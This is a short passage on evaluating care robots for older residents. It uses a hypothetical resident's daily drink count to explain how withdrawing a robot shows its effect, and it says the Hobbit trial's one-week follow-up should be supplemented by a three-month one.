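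Removing the robot can also produce evidence. Suppose a carer records that a resident has five drinks a day before the robot arrives, seven while it is there and five after it leaves. The return to five suggests that the robot caused the increase, which a before-and-after comparison could not show. If the number stays at seven, the resident may have formed a habit, or the weather may have turned warm. If it falls to four, she may have stopped going to the kitchen herself, in which case the team has to help her start again.

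Hobbit's researchers returned about a week after the trial to repeat their questionnaires. That is long enough to learn whether somebody misses the robot, but too soon to see whether cancelled visits or lost routines have resumed. A second follow-up after three months would show this, and the team should budget for it when planning the first.
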